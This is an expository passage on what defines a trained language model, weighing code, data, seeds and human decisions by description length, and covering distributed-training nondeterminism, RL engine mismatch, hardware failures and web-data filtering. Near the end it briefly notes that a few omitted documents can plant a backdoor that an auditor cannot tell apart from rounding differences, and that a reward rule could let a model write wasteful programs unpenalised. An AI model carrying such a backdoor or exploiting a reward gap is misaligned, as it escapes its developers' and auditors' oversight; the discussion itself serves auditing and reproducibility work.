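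AMD's team tested the difference between speed and effect directly. Its model sends each token through six of 64 small networks, called experts, which sit on different GPUs. In the usual design, the chips have to wait while the data travels between them. Liu and colleagues at AMD rearranged the connections so that a layer can begin with slightly out-of-date numbers while the latest ones are still on their way. If $h_k$ is the usual input to the next layer $f_{k+1}$, and $\hat{h}_k$ is the version already available, then

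$$h_{k+1} = h_k + f_{k+1}(\hat{h}_k)$$

With this change, training processed 12.7% more text in the same time. The change also altered the calculation, so the resulting weights could not be the same. To see whether it made the model worse, the team trained versions with and without it on 200 billion tokens, using the same random seeds and other settings. Their average benchmark scores were 50.38 and 50.33.

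In a separate comparison of the same length, Liu and colleagues added a gate to the attention step, which lets the network shrink each number in the result by a different amount before passing it on. The gate takes one line of mathematics and raised the average from 49.86 to 50.33. Half a point is a small gap between single training runs, so the exact figures should be read with caution. Still, the gate appears to have made the model slightly better, and a programmer could add it to microgpt in a few lines. The rearranged communication needed special software to overlap data transfers with calculation, yet it left the scores almost unchanged.

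## The case for counting data and decisions instead of lines of code

AMD's comparisons suggest that a piece of code's length is a poor guide to how much it changes the model. Some people conclude that lines of code are the wrong unit, whether the total is 200 or several million. They think data determines how a machine learning model behaves, much as instructions determine how ordinary software behaves, so an inspector should count the data and the decisions people made about training.

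Karpathy, who later wrote microgpt, was an early advocate of this view. His essay *Software 2.0* (discussed in Boykis, 2017) compares training with compiling. An ordinary programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that the computer runs. In Software 2.0, the source code usually consists of a dataset and the outline of a network. Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the finished network. By this analogy, microgpt's training loop is part of the compiler. That is consistent with Karpathy's later claim that the script is the complete algorithm, because a compiler can be complete without containing the programs that people compile with it.

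Karpathy's evidence was how developers spent their time. He wrote that network designs and training systems were becoming standard, so most of the active work was collecting, cleaning and labelling examples. When a network failed on a rare case, its developers added more examples of that case instead of changing the code. The K2 Team similarly changed the folder names in the recordings to stop its model looking for /workspace. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to alignment, the problem of getting a model to try to do what people want. They say that most current methods program a model's behaviour only indirectly, by shaping the data it learns from.

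### Measuring code and data in the same unit

To compare a dataset with a program, we need a unit that suits both. The description length of an object is the number of bits in a complete specification of it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition of the shortest such specification, known as Kolmogorov complexity:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

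Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer and $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ that prints $x$ and stops. A file containing "ab" a million times has a very short description, because a program can print it with a loop. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

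A training pipeline supplies one description of the weights it produces. Let $C$ be the code, $D$ the data, $R$ the random seeds and the order in which the machines did their arithmetic, and $H$ the human decisions that none of these record. Anyone who had all four could repeat the run and get the same weights $\theta$, so

$$K(\theta) \le |C| + |D| + |R| + |H| + c$$

where $c$ is a small allowance for the instructions that fit the pieces together. The order of arithmetic has to be there because, with rounding, adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total.

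Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same unlabelled examples, network design, initial weights, optimizer and settings. Alice sends only the labels, and Bob repeats the training and ends up with Alice's weights. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) expresses this as a conditional length. Given the data, the initial weights and the training procedure, the trained model takes no further bits to describe.

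### Why the sum is only an upper bound

The pipeline may be a longer description of what it produces than necessary. If training meant averaging a million 8-byte measurements, the data would take up 8 MB, but the average itself would fit in 8 bytes. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) likewise notes that Alice and Bob's method is one way to compress a model and its data together, but not necessarily the best.

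Nobody can settle the matter by proving that no shorter description exists. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that every formal proof system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular file needs a description longer than that. A program of 200 lines with 40 characters each is 64,000 bits long, so nobody could rule out by proof that a program of that size prints the weights of a given large model, however unlikely such a program may be.

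Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2018, learned without any human data, from the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. Yet its networks are large and play better than any person. A fairly short package that also recorded the seeds and arithmetic would determine AlphaZero's weights, as the second sense of "defines" requires. A reviewer who read that package would still have to run it to find out which move the network would make in a given position.

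Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this difficulty because it ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. They consider only programs that finish within a set time and choose the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Epiplexity is the length of that program. An inspector also has limited computing time, so a short recipe is little help if finding out what it makes requires the $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations of the largest K2 run.

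### The accounting for one model

*K2-Horizon* gives enough figures for a rough account of that largest model, the flagship. It has 379 billion weights, which take up 758 GB at two bytes each. The pre-training data released for the whole family is 21.6 TB, about 28 times as much.

The K2 Team gives no line counts for its code, but a deliberately high guess is enough here. If each of its repositories held a million lines of 40 characters each, they would total about 700 MB. If the outside libraries were as long as the Chrome browser's code, which Carmack put at up to 30 million lines, they would add another 1.2 GB.

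| Item | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship's weights | 758 GB | 1 |
| Released pre-training data | 21.6 TB | 28 times |
| Code, including libraries, on a high guess | 1.9 GB | 1/400 |
| Random seeds | A few bytes each | Negligible |
| Forty rollbacks | 190 bytes | 1/4,000,000,000 |

Even if the guess about the code is ten times too low, code is less than a thousandth of the total. People who count 200 lines and people who count millions disagree mostly about that fraction.

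A seed of a few bytes can replace a very long list of random choices. The K2 Team sorted 7.75 billion web documents by quality and topic. Recording an arbitrary order for that many documents would take about 30 GB. The team instead shuffled its text with fixed seeds, so the same seeds, input and software settings reproduce the same order. The table leaves out any record of the arithmetic, which could take far more space than the seeds if the machines did not repeat the operations in a fixed order.

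The ratio of 28 could be too high or too low. The K2 Team kept a copy of the weights at four bytes each during training, and the ratio would be 14 if measured against that copy. Four of the smaller models share a body of text, but the flagship had its own mixture, so it was not trained on every released file. All six models together take up 933 GB, which gives a ratio of 23. The ratio could be too low because the release leaves out some text, including about 9.4 trillion tokens that the team had prepared from public datasets and another 1.9 trillion of multilingual text.

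File formats also matter, since text compresses well. The flagship itself provides a way to estimate how well. If a model gives the next token a probability of one quarter, Alice can identify that token to Bob in two bits, and the better the model predicts, the fewer bits she needs. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this method to compress the labels of standard image collections. For a language model that reads $n$ tokens per step, the whole text takes

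$$\frac{n}{\ln 2} \sum_k L(\theta_k; B_k) \text{ bits}$$

where $L(\theta_k; B_k)$ is the loss at step $k$, and the division by $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms to bits. The K2 Team trained the flagship on 7.05 trillion tokens in one phase and 8.05 trillion in another, and the loss near the end of each was about 0.88 and 0.98. Using those values throughout gives 2.5 TB. The true total would be somewhat higher, because the loss was higher early on. So even after very good compression, the text is more than three times as long as the weights.

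By this accounting, if the aim is to give somebody the flagship model, the weights are a shorter description than the code and data that produced them. That is awkward for anyone who says the pipeline is the real specification of the model.

The weights file may be far longer than necessary too. Finzi and colleagues warn that the size of the stored weights can greatly overestimate the information in them. Their rule of thumb estimates that information by adding up how far the loss stood above its final value over training. In the flagship's second phase, the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, reached 1.01 by step 50,000 and ended at 0.98. If it fell in straight lines between those points, the sum is about 40 GB, or a twentieth of the weights file. This leaves out the first phase, in which the model started from random weights. The rule is also only a heuristic here, because the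 related bound that Yang and colleagues prove is for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, and a loss of 0.98 is far from a near-perfect fit.

### What a decision costs in bits

The K2 Team rolled the flagship's pre-training back 40 times, which means it resumed from an earlier checkpoint than the latest one and discarded the training since. The run lasted 450,000 steps. Any number up to 450,000 fits in 19 bits, since $\log_2 450{,}000 \approx 18.8$. To record a rollback, someone would have to write down the step at which the team stopped and the step from which it resumed:

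$$40 \times 2 \times 19 = 1{,}520 \text{ bits} = 190 \text{ bytes}$$

That is about the length of a long sentence. A more careful scheme would need only 150 bytes, because the team saved checkpoints about every 250 steps, which left about 1,800 places to resume from.

Nobody could work out those 190 bytes by reading the training code, because most of the rollbacks followed a jump in the loss and engineers decided on some of them by hand. The bytes would also be an incomplete record. Repeating exactly the same calculation on the same text would have produced the same jump, so when a replay got past that point safely, something in the data or the arithmetic must have been different. A complete description would have to include that difference.

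Other decisions are even smaller. The K2 Team first planned to use 67 million tokens per step for the flagship, then compared larger and smaller batches in small models and settled on 34 million. Recording which of the two it chose takes one bit, but the choice doubled the number of updates the model received from the same text. The team also compared three mixtures of training text, and recording that choice takes 1.6 bits. One mixture was 36.8% web text and another was 23.0%, a difference of about 3 trillion tokens over the 22 trillion on which the team trained four of its models. Neither decision adds anything to $H$, because the settings file already records the batch size and the data already reflects the mixture. The larger terms already include most of what people decided, which is partly why $H$ is small.

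A few bits can therefore matter a great deal. An encryption key may be only 16 bytes long, but someone who has studied the encryption program still can't open a file without it. In the earlier example of the pharmacy's spam filter, if the clerk's least favourite supplier had sent 40 messages, the false labels would amount to 40 bits, or 5 bytes. Description length counts those 5 bytes the same as 5 bytes of harmless text. The measure supports the claim that a count of code leaves out nearly all of what goes into a model, but it doesn't show which parts of the data or which decisions deserve an inspector's attention.

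### Whether the data counts as public input

People who think the program is short can answer that counting the training data treats an input as part of the program. We don't count the source files a compiler processes as part of the compiler. Much of the text used in training is public and would exist even if nobody trained a model on it. Without the data, the high guess for the K2 pipeline falls from many terabytes to about 2 GB, almost all of it code.

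The K2 family makes this reply more persuasive. *K2-Horizon* reports that the models with 3.7 billion and 36 billion weights were trained on the same batches of text at every step of pre-training. Given that text and the training software, the descriptions of the two pre-trained models would differ mainly in model design and a few settings.

The reply succeeds as a claim about the method, because a reader can learn how a compiler works without seeing any particular source file, and how a language model learns without seeing its training text. The reply also holds for the claim that code fixes the weights, but only if everyone has exactly the same data, seeds, arithmetic and record of interventions. Using public data does not guarantee that everyone has the same data, since websites change and developers rarely publish the exact text they used. Synthetic text adds a further condition, because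 about 10 trillion of the tokens used for the K2 family came from other models.

The reply doesn't justify the claim that a reviewer needs to read only the code. Someone who wants to know whether a browser is safe needs to read its source code, even if they trust the compiler. In Karpathy's analogy the dataset is the source code, so the reviewer should be reading the training text. The text is public, so the reviewer is allowed to read it, but at 300 words a minute, or roughly 400 tokens, one person would need about 70,000 years without a break to read the flagship's 15.1 trillion pre-training tokens.

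Reviewers can read a sample instead. The K2 Team built a tool that displays random documents from its data, and says that reading them exposed many problems and was one of its most valuable practices. But sampling is poor at finding the kind of fault that worried Saltzer and Schroeder, which ordinary use does not reveal. If one document in a million contains a harmful pattern, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of including such a document.

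Reading everything would not be enough to predict a model's behavior either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that training data does not specify a unique solution. Many different sets of weights can fit the same text equally well, yet behave differently on inputs unlike anything in it. The seeds, arithmetic and interventions determine which set a run produces, but a reviewer with a full list of them would still need to test the weights to find out how the model behaves.

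## Whether distributed training changes what the model learns

AMD's team changed its model's calculation to keep the chips busy, but most of the code that spreads a run over many machines is only meant to carry out the calculation that a single machine would do if it were big enough. If the code succeeds, people who think the training program is short can fairly leave it out.

The K2 Team had to use many machines to train its flagship. For each of the 379 billion weights, training has to store the weight itself, its entry in the gradient and Adam's two running averages. At four bytes per number, that comes to about 6 TB. *K2-Horizon* gives the memory of each GPU as 141 GB, so these numbers alone would fill 43 GPUs, without counting intermediate results. Even with enough memory, one A100 would have taken over 200 years to do the arithmetic.

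### Five ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs processes a different part of the batch, and the groups then average their gradients. The flagship's batch holds 4,096 sequences of text, so 128 groups would take 32 sequences each. In the basic version, every group keeps a full copy of the model, but the K2 Team saved memory by giving each GPU a small share of the weights and having it fetch the rest one layer at a time.

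Tensor parallelism splits each layer's tables of weights across GPUs, which then have to exchange partial results in every layer. The K2 Team therefore split the flagship's tables only among the eight GPUs of one server, where the connections are fastest.

Expert parallelism, which AMD's model uses, spreads a network's experts over several GPUs. Most of the flagship's layers have 192 experts, and each token goes to eight of them. The team placed 24 experts on each of the same eight GPUs, and the software sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts.

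The K2 Team used context parallelism only for the flagship's longest sequences, splitting each into four pieces on separate GPUs. Attention at each position uses all the earlier text, so a GPU working on a later piece collects the keys and values from the earlier ones.

Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes its results to the next. The K2 Team's software does not offer it. On the team's previous model, the time GPUs spent idle outweighed the memory saved. Other developers use it, and the AIH Training Team (2025) says in *MoFa* that large runs almost always combine several of these methods.

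### Why the answer should be the same

For data parallelism, the reason is that the loss is an average. If $R$ groups take equal shares $B_1, \dots, B_R$ of the batch $B$, then

$$\nabla L(\theta; B) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \nabla L(\theta; B_r)$$

Averaging the groups' gradients gives the gradient of the whole batch, so the optimizer makes the same update as it would on one machine.

Tensor parallelism splits a long sum into shorter ones. To multiply the list (1, 2, 3, 4) by the weights (5, 6, 7, 8), a single GPU adds 5, 12, 21 and 32 to get 70. Two GPUs could each take half of the products, get 17 and 53, and add those to get 70. Context parallelism does the same with the sums in attention. The other two methods only change which chip does a given piece of the calculation, without splitting any sums.

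These identities are exact and support Karpathy's claim that the mathematics is identical. But they assume that the machines add without error, that the code splits the work correctly, and that the software generating text in reinforcement learning matches the software that trains on it. Each assumption can fail in practice.

### The order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 from that leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. The K2 Team did most of the flagship's calculations in a 16-bit format, in which even 256 + 1 gives 256, but added up the gradients in 32 bits.

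*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows how common the problem is. In its test, a computer added four numbers and their negatives, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Dividing a sum among eight GPUs groups the numbers differently from dividing it among four, so the layout of a run affects the last digits of its results. Those digits can also differ between runs with the same layout. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a model generates text, results vary because the server handles different numbers of requests together, and the software changes the order of addition to suit the number. The lab found that a popular explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and each adds its result to the total as it finishes, is mostly wrong for generating text. Repeating one matrix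 multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, because programmers have found ways to fix the order of addition without losing much speed.

The popular explanation is partly right for training. Thinking Machines Lab names an exception, the backward pass of FlashAttention (a widely used fast method for computing attention), where fixing the order of additions makes the computation substantially slower. According to *DASH* (2026), gradients differ by around 0.0001 between runs when that order is left free, and are identical when it is fixed.

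Each step starts from the weights that the last one left, so even a difference that small makes two runs very unlikely to finish with the same weights. A tiny difference can also have a sudden effect in a network with experts, which sends each token to the eight experts with the highest scores. When two scores are almost equal, a change in the last digit can send the token to a different expert.

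### What it costs to repeat a run exactly

Rounding is deterministic, so a developer who fixes the order of every sum can get the same weights twice. How difficult this is depends on how much the second set of machines may differ from the first. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that its guarantee covers only one release of the software on one platform. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model, fixed the order throughout training and text generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this added "minimal performance overhead" and helps them track down hardware and software faults.

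Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further. In *OPEN-1B* (2026) they describe a model with 1.6 billion weights whose training anyone can check one step at a time, down to the last bit, on an Nvidia or Apple GPU or an ordinary processor. Fixing the order of addition was only part of the work:

- Some chips calculate $a \times b + c$ in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The team made them all round twice.
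- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the team made the other chips do the same.
- Different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed. The team replaced their generators with a formula that calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the list.
- Ordinary data-loading software delivers the text in a different order when the number of GPUs changes. The team wrote its own, which fixes the sequence first and divides it among the machines afterwards.

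On six servers with eight GPUs each, this software processed about 217,000 tokens per second. An optimized PyTorch version of the same model processed 1,136,000, so making training exactly repeatable slowed it by a factor of about five. Donaghy and colleagues had enough compute for only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what the similar-sized OLMo 2 model received, and their model scores lower on benchmarks.

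Open-1B's code, data and seeds determine its weights. They can therefore define a language model in this sense, though a small one, but the arithmetic must also be completely specified. A short program normally leaves that to the libraries and the chips.

Checking the result is also slow. Judging by the speed of the original run, one of its GPUs would need about 15 minutes to repeat a single step, and the run had 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

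### Faults that don't stop the run

Errors in the code that divides a training run across GPUs can do more damage than rounding. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, found such an error while training SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights. Its *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) lists a "subtle tensor parallelism bug" among the troubles that published research tends to leave out. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the playbook, the model was doing worse than its developers expected after a trillion tokens. They found that every GPU in a tensor-parallel group had started from the same random seed, when each should have had its own. They fixed the error and restarted the run from the beginning. The final run used 11 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), so the abandoned run had used about 9% as much text as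 the final one.

Each GPU in the group creates its own slice of the weights. With the same seed, each draws the same random numbers, so the slices begin as copies of one another. Two units in a layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights produce the same output, receive the same gradient and make the same update, so in exact arithmetic they stay identical throughout training. A layer made of two such halves could learn no more than a layer of half the width. The copies in SmolLM3 may not have been exact, and rounding would slowly have separated them, but the fault was serious enough for the model's developers to throw away a trillion tokens of training.

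The fix added each GPU's number to the random seed. A program for one machine has no such line, because it creates all its weights from a single stream of random numbers. Someone who read microgpt to understand SmolLM3 would therefore have had no reason to look for the fault. The same run also had a data loader that slowed down as training went on, but replacing it changed only the training speed.

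Open-1B had a fault of this kind too. To regain some of the speed lost to exact repetition, Donaghy and colleagues did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. In an early run, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The team traced this to its attention code, which was returning a gradient of zero for the queries, so the network had no direct signal about how to improve them. Another set of weights, which multiplies the queries and keys, kept growing to compensate. The team rescaled the gradients so that the 8-bit format could represent them, and removed the multiplying weights as a precaution.

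That code made the same error every time, so anyone who repeated one of the faulty steps would have got exactly the same zeros and correctly concluded that the developers had followed their program. Exact repetition can expose a secret change to a run, but not a mistake in the published code.

People who hold the short-program view would describe these as equipment faults, like the PyTorch error in GPT-4.5's training, and that is fair for the faults that developers notice. Hugging Face noticed its fault because the model did worse than expected, and Gensyn's team noticed theirs because a graph slowly rose. A fault that did less harm to the average score, or that affected only unusual inputs, could easily remain in a released model, and someone who read only the intended program would not find it.

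### Two engines in reinforcement learning

In microgpt, the same function predicts tokens during training and when generating names. Large-scale reinforcement learning usually separates the two jobs, because software that generates text quickly needs a different design from software that calculates gradients. Even with the same weights, the K2 Team's two engines, SGLang and Megatron-LM, give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

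In reinforcement learning, the engine that generates attempts and the engine that trains on them can compute different probabilities for the same text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list several causes in a post: the engines may divide the model among different numbers of GPUs, run on different types of chip, or use different code for the same operation. Reinforcement learning assumes that the model being trained produced the attempts, so if the probabilities differ, training uses attempts from a slightly different model.

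The usual correction is to multiply each token's contribution to the update by an importance ratio:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{p_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}$ is the probability the training engine gives token $y_t$, and $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the probability the generating engine gave it. (Both also depend on the task.) Suppose the generating engine gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gives it 0.12. In 100 attempts, the token will appear about 10 times, whereas the training engine would have produced it about 12 times. Weighting each appearance by 1.2 corrects for the difference.

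Small disagreements can compound over a long attempt. If the training engine's probability were 0.1% higher for every one of 10,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole attempt would be $1.001^{10{,}000}$, or about 22,000. The K2 Team avoids such large ratios by correcting each token separately and capping its ratio at 2. This keeps any one token from dominating an update, but it makes the correction inexact, since a token with a true ratio of 5 gets a weight of only 2.

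The team uses the same ratio for a second kind of mismatch. Its largest tasks take so long that the team updates the weights while attempts are still in progress, so an older version of the model may write the beginning of an attempt and a newer version may write the end. The software records which version produced each token and compares the training engine's probability for the token with the recorded version's probability.

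When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model without correcting for the disagreement between the engines, training became unstable. Importance weighting helped to stabilise it. So did making the engines calculate exactly the same probabilities, which brought the KL divergence, an average of the difference between their log-probabilities, to zero. The instability came from unintended numerical differences that would hardly matter to someone using the model. The experiment also suggests that the engines don't need to agree exactly if the developer corrects for the difference.

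NVIDIA's documentation page *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* reports several accuracy faults in reinforcement learning that came from tensor parallelism, and warns that small deviations can grow from one update to the next. Compressing the weights to generate text faster adds further differences. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a compressed model that switched to different experts partway through an attempt.

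Making the engines agree exactly now slows them down less than it used to. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 61.5% for an early version, which SGLang's developers later reduced to about 34%. The overhead is extra running time, since a thread on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives times of 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the early version. These versions add numbers in the same order for batches of any size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends this to engines with different GPU counts by using the same tree-shaped order of addition however the work is divided.

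There is a second reason for the K2 Team's rule that an infrastructure failure, such as a crashed sandbox, must never count as zero reward. If the attempts that crashed were the ones that would have succeeded, the false zeros would make the task look too hard.

Applying this rule requires judgement about what caused a failure. If an attempt runs out of tokens, the team attributes this to the model. The score still counts towards the group's average, but the software doesn't train on the unfinished attempt, so it never directly penalises the model for running out. The team also attributes a badly formed tool request to the model, and this can reduce the score. But if a program the model wrote uses too much memory, the cluster's management software may shut down the sandbox, which the team treats as an infrastructure error. A model could therefore, in principle, write wasteful programs without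 training ever discouraging it.

### How often the hardware fails

The best-known record of hardware problems during training comes from Meta's 2024 run for the largest Llama 3 model. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites it alongside a newer record from the cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs that trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. Lablup's software managed that cluster.

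| Cluster | GPUs | Period | Failures | Average time between failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 3 hours | At most 51,000 |
| Solar Open | 504 | 55 days | 17 | 3 days | 39,000 |

The two rates are close, at about one failure for every five years that a single GPU runs. The comparison is rough because Meta counted unexpected interruptions, while Lablup's 17 events include cases of poor performance. The figures still suggest that the newer run had fewer failures mainly because it used fewer GPUs.

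Reflection used far more compute for Beam. Its reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Extrapolating from the rates in the table gives around 140 to 180 expected failures, but Beam's newer GB300 chips may fail more or less often.

A failed GPU normally stops a pre-training run, since the others can't finish the step without it. The developers then restart from the latest checkpoint, which *MoFa* describes as containing the weights, the optimizer's averages and the state of the random number generators. If the checkpoint is complete and the software delivers the same text in the same order, the failure only delays the run. Restarting on fewer GPUs could change the order of addition and, with ordinary data-loading software, the order of the text. The Solar Open cluster kept three of its 63 servers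 as spares, which lets a run keep the same layout after a server fails.

Slow machines are harder to detect. Lablup found that three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a run, often because the server had slowed down without reporting an error. In pre-training, the other servers wait for the slow one. In the K2 Team's reinforcement learning, a delay can also make the model's attempts at tasks too old to use.

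### A different model or a worse one

Exact repetition takes a lot of effort, and defenders of the short program can question whether it is worthwhile. Developers already choose the random seed arbitrarily and shuffle the text. If they are content with whichever model results, they have no reason to object to one that differs only because of rounding. Training also works even though the choice of batch changes the gradient at every step.

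This is probably right about average quality. The OLMo 2 developers averaged three mid-training runs that used different random orders, which would make little sense if the orders had produced very different models. The K2 Team trained four models on the same text in two different orders, and the loss curves have nearly the same shape. This second piece of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models differed in size and the team divided each curve by its own final value, so the curves had to meet at the end.

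A direct test would train the same large model several times, changing only the seed or the order of addition, and compare the results on many kinds of input. Each repetition would cost as much as the original run. Without such tests, a developer has trouble telling whether a poor result comes from chance or a fault. When SmolLM3 fell behind, its developers had to decide whether the shortfall was large enough to investigate.

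The argument about noise applies only to errors that push the weights in no particular direction. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 16-bit version of Open-1B on the same text in the same order. By the end, its loss differed from the 8-bit model's by about 0.2. The 8-bit format rounds much more coarsely at every step, so the errors don't simply cancel out. The difference is close to the gap of 0.26 between OpenAI's GPT-2 and Karpathy's copy, which Karpathy attributed to different training text.

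Two models of equal average quality may still differ in ways that matter to an auditor. Suppose a developer publishes its code and data, and an auditor repeats the training and gets slightly different weights. The difference could come from rounding, or from a few documents that the developer left out of the published data. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular input. An auditor who has to accept small differences can't tell these explanations apart by comparing the weights. Exact repetition removes that uncertainty for Open-1B's pre-training, but the auditor would still need to check the published text for anything harmful.

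## Data selection and synthetic training text

An auditor who reads a model's published training text sees only what its developer kept. Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages for Beam's pre-training text and discarded most of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the process in enough detail to trace a page from the crawl to the training batch. Reflection used ordinary code for some of the choices and trained models for others, but people wrote the rules, prompts and cut-offs for both.

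### From a web page to a training batch

Web pages arrive as HTML from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, or from another supplier. Reflection extracts the text with its own parser because open-source parsers often damage or drop formulas and code. PDF files go through a trained model that transcribes an image of each page, so some of the human writing in Beam's data has already passed through another network. On blank or unclear pages, this model sometimes repeats itself endlessly or produces text that isn't there, so Reflection trained a detector that catches 99.3% of severe repetitions.

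Next, software computes a short fingerprint of each web page's text and keeps one page per fingerprint, which left Reflection with 97 billion documents. Small trained classifiers pick out pages on mathematics, code, and other science and engineering, and a language identifier separates the rest into English and everything else. This sorting allows each subject to have its own filters. A widely used set of general rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text that Reflection used, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

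Many of the remaining pages are near-copies, such as the same news report on two sites. To find them, software breaks each document into overlapping runs of tokens, gives every run a pseudo-random number and notes the smallest. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in two documents, the chance that both have the same smallest number is

$$\Pr[\min h(A) = \min h(B)] = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

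If two documents have 100 distinct runs between them and share 80, they will match about 80% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers gives a quick estimate of the overlap, and a slower comparison then checks the likely pairs. Code carries out these steps, following rules people set for which copy to keep. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team ranks Wikipedia near the top of its sources and general web crawls at the bottom, so if a blog copies a Wikipedia article, the code removes the blog's version.

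Rule filters come next. These are conditions such as a minimum length for the document or for its average word. To find good ones, Reflection had a language model score a few thousand documents per subject from 0 to 4, following a handwritten prompt. Software then tried many rules and measured how much each raised the average score for the share of text it removed:

$$e(F) = \frac{\bar{q}_{\text{keep}} - \bar{q}}{r}$$

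Here $\bar{q}$ is the average score before filtering, $\bar{q}_{\text{keep}}$ is the average score of the text that the filter $F$ keeps, and $r$ is the fraction of tokens it removes. A rule that raises the average from 2.0 to 2.3 by removing a fifth of the tokens has an efficiency of 1.5. Before choosing a rule, the team inspected the documents that the most efficient candidates would remove and keep. It sometimes changed the threshold or chose a rule further down the list. The final rule may be a single line of code, but choosing it depended on both the model's scores and the team's reading of the documents.

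For the final filter, a large language model with another handwritten prompt labelled several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not. Reflection trained a small classifier to predict those labels, since running the large model on every page would cost too much. The classifier sorted the English text into twenty tiers with equal numbers of tokens, and Reflection kept the top nine. In its experiments, the best number of tiers rose from three for the smallest models to six for the largest ones tested. The team went up to nine because it guessed that Beam, with a much longer training run, would need more variety still.

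| Step | What makes the choice | English web text left, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, removal of exact copies, sorting | Code, then small trained classifiers | 100.8 trillion |
| Removal of near-copies | Code, with a threshold and a ranking set by people | 47.0 trillion |
| Rule filters | Code, with rules that people chose using a model's scores | 14.9 trillion |
| Quality classifier | A trained model, with a cut-off set by people | 6.7 trillion |

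Selection kept less than 7% of the English text but 35% of the mathematics. Another developer could reasonably keep a different 7%. The K2 Team graded its web documents with three public classifiers and used the highest grade, so a page that only one classifier rates highly can still reach the top tier. That tier holds 980 billion of the 6.75 trillion graded tokens.

Decontamination removes documents that contain benchmark questions, because a model trained on them may get an inflated score. Reflection drops a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item. The K2 Team searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. When it compiled its figures, it had removed 88,625 documents and had two collections left to finish. People choose the benchmarks and code does the matching, so anyone who tests the K2 models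 on a benchmark outside those 18 can't assume that its questions are absent from the training text. Both methods would miss a paraphrased or translated question, as the K2 Team points out for its own.

### Mixing, tokenizing and packing

Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Beam's mixture is 35% English web text, 35% code, 24% science and engineering, and 5% web text in other languages. The run used 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion of them were distinct, because Reflection repeated the text it valued most.

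The K2 Team chose between three data mixtures by forecasting how larger models trained on them would score on benchmarks. In test runs with 1.5 billion weights, the mixture with the most question-and-answer and instruction text had the best average over 13 benchmarks, 40.5, and the one with the most web text had the worst, 36.6. But small models may gain quickly from a little dense material and then stop improving, while larger ones can go on learning from web text. So the team trained 33 small models on each mixture, fitted curves to their losses, and used the curves to predict the losses of much larger models. It then used a second set of formulas to convert those losses into benchmark scores. At 31 billion weights, the predicted order was reversed, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one.

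The team followed the forecast, which extrapolated about 20 times beyond the largest test model and 340 times beyond the longest test run. The production mixtures all descend from the web-heavy candidate, so no full-size model is available to check whether the reversal is real. The predicted gap is only about two points on average, but the mathematics-heavy mixture was predicted to do best on the two mathematics competitions, so a mixture can change what a model is good at more than it changes the average score.

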